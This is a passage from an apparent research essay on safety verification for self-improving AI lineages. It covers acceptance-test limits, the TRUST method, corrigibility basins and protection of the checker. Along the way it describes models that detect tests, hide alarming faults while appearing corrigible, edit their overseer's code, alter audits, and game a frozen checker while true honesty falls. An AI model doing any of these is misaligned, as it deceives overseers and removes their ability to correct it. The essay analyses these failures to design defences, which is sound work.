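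As the allowances shrink, an acceptance test must reject more and more safe changes to be sure of rejecting the unsafe ones. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, calculates this effect for a test that scores each proposed change, with safe changes scoring on average one standard deviation higher than unsafe ones. To accept only one unsafe change in a million, the test needs a threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe average. Only about 87 safe changes in a million score that high. Scrivens proves that if the allowances shrink like 1/k², or any other power of k that gives a finite sum, such a test can be expected to accept only a finite number of safe changes, even in an endless lineage.

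Requiring a proof of safety avoids the problem, since it can rule out every unsafe change and still allow many safe ones. Scrivens gives a comparison figure of about 500,000 accepted changes in a million. For large models, however, such proofs are mostly infeasible.

The other solution is to gather more evidence. In the test that Wu and colleagues analyse, the number of comparisons needed depends on the logarithm of the allowance. About 9,500 comparisons are enough for a 90% chance of accepting a true gain of five percentage points at the first attempt, and about 25,000 are enough at the thousandth. A gate that can make nearly three times as many comparisons can therefore keep accepting useful changes for a thousand rounds. This works only if the comparisons reveal the difference, and even 25,000 are little help if a dishonest model detects that every question is a test.

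*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) loosens the requirement instead. Its method, TRUST, tolerates losses smaller than a set margin and limits the expected share of accepted changes with losses beyond that margin. Across two language models and three benchmarks, an average of 45.6% of the changes accepted by the simple higher-score rule made the agent worse, compared with 2.8% under TRUST. TRUST also ended with higher scores than the stricter statistical gates.

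That tradeoff is good for ordinary skills but poor for a property that has to last. If the margin is half a percentage point, 100 accepted changes could each lower honesty by slightly less than that, for a total drop of almost 50 points, without any of them counting as an error. Wu and colleagues mention the same problem in medical prediction software, where statisticians call it bio-creep. A limit on the share of bad changes is also too weak if one bad change can disable all later checks.

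### A basin of corrigibility

The methods so far rely on other people or programs to check the model, but the model might also help. A system is corrigible if it allows people to correct it and assists them, for example by reporting its own faults. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested in 2017 that corrigible systems may form a broad basin of attraction. A slightly flawed but corrigible model would tell its overseers about the flaw and try to make its successor more corrigible. Small errors would then shrink over the rounds. Designers would have to get the first model into the basin but would not have to specify its values exactly.

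By contrast, an agent that protects a fixed goal also protects any mistake in that goal. Finnveden and colleagues point to a related advantage of systems that simply try to do what a central authority intends. Such a system can ask when it meets an unfamiliar case, so it does not need to know how the authority's values apply everywhere.

The basin would resemble that of the filter that removes half of a model's misleading answers as long as their share is below 20%. Here the overseers make the repairs, which they can do only while the model reports its flaws. A broad basin protects against many small errors, but a single round that makes the model flawed enough to start hiding its flaws takes the lineage out of the basin, even after a thousand good rounds.

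One objection is that a model's willingness to accept correction may itself be flawed. A model that has learned to keep its overseers satisfied will report small faults and hide the ones that would alarm them. It will look corrigible and may train its successor to look corrigible too. Another objection is that the overseers' wishes can change. A model that gradually persuades people to approve of what it does can remain perfectly obedient while what they want from it changes. Yudkowsky has also argued that corrigibility is unnatural for capable, goal-directed systems, since nearly any long-term goal gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown. On this view, making the models more capable would push them out of the basin of corrigibility.

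Researchers could test part of the idea by training two models that differ slightly in how readily they report their own faults, letting each help train a successor, and measuring whether the difference shrinks. The result would support the idea only if the difference shrank over several rounds, and in situations where honest reporting puts the model at a disadvantage.

### When the checker changes too

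Every method of correction needs some part that the lineage leaves intact. If the program that counts the votes of three copies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking permanently in each round, there is a 63% chance that it will break within 1,000 rounds. After it breaks, the bit decays as fast as it would without correction.

Wu and colleagues let their models change the training procedure or the task code, but not the evaluator, the test data, the acceptance program or the record of allowances already used. Anyone who changes this protected layer needs a separate argument that the new version works, because evidence gathered under the old rule does not justify a new one. The SICA agent had no such protection and could edit the code of its own overseer. Pu and colleagues warn that a system could also alter audits and the means of restoring earlier versions.

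Freezing the checker has a drawback too, since the models learn to satisfy it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) constructs an extreme case, a program that runs the checker on itself and then behaves so that it is an improvement if the checker rejects it and worthless if the checker accepts it. So no checker that always reaches a verdict can accept all improvements and nothing else, as one would expect from Rice's theorem. The result also covers checkers that make random choices with a limited chance of error.

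A checker can avoid the paradox by measuring only what a program does within a fixed time and by considering a finite list of proposals. But Moser and colleagues also construct a sequence of updates in which this limited score rises in every round while the true score falls. For example, a model might learn in each round to answer one more test question honestly but start to mislead on two questions outside the test, and a frozen checker would approve every update.

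Developers may thus have to replace the checker sometimes, and they can make this safer by doing it rarely. If they replace it once every hundred rounds, a thousand rounds contain ten replacements. If each replacement had a 0.1% chance of installing a faulty checker, the total risk would be at most 1%, compared with 63% if every round carried that risk. People could also examine ten replacements far more thoroughly than a thousand updates.

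Developers could test a new checker on models they have deliberately made dishonest. If it catches all 300 out of 300, its failure rate on models of that kind is probably below 1%. The test gives little evidence about forms of dishonesty that nobody thought to include. For a while, developers could also require both the old and the new checker to approve each change. But they could not keep adding checkers, because if each one independently rejects 5% of good changes, a good change has only a 36% chance of passing twenty.

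The reference copy needs similar care. Separate organisations could each store the first model, the original test questions and a short digital fingerprint of every file. Someone would then have to change most of the copies in the same way to alter the reference unnoticed. A person or program must still compare new models with the reference, and an evaluator that has lost its fixed standards may pass almost everything.

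People can provide a check from outside the self-modifying system, as long as they see the evidence for themselves. Many already receive more AI-written work than they can read. If they approve changes based on a model's summary of the test results, each round of modification can alter what they see, and their check is no longer outside the system.
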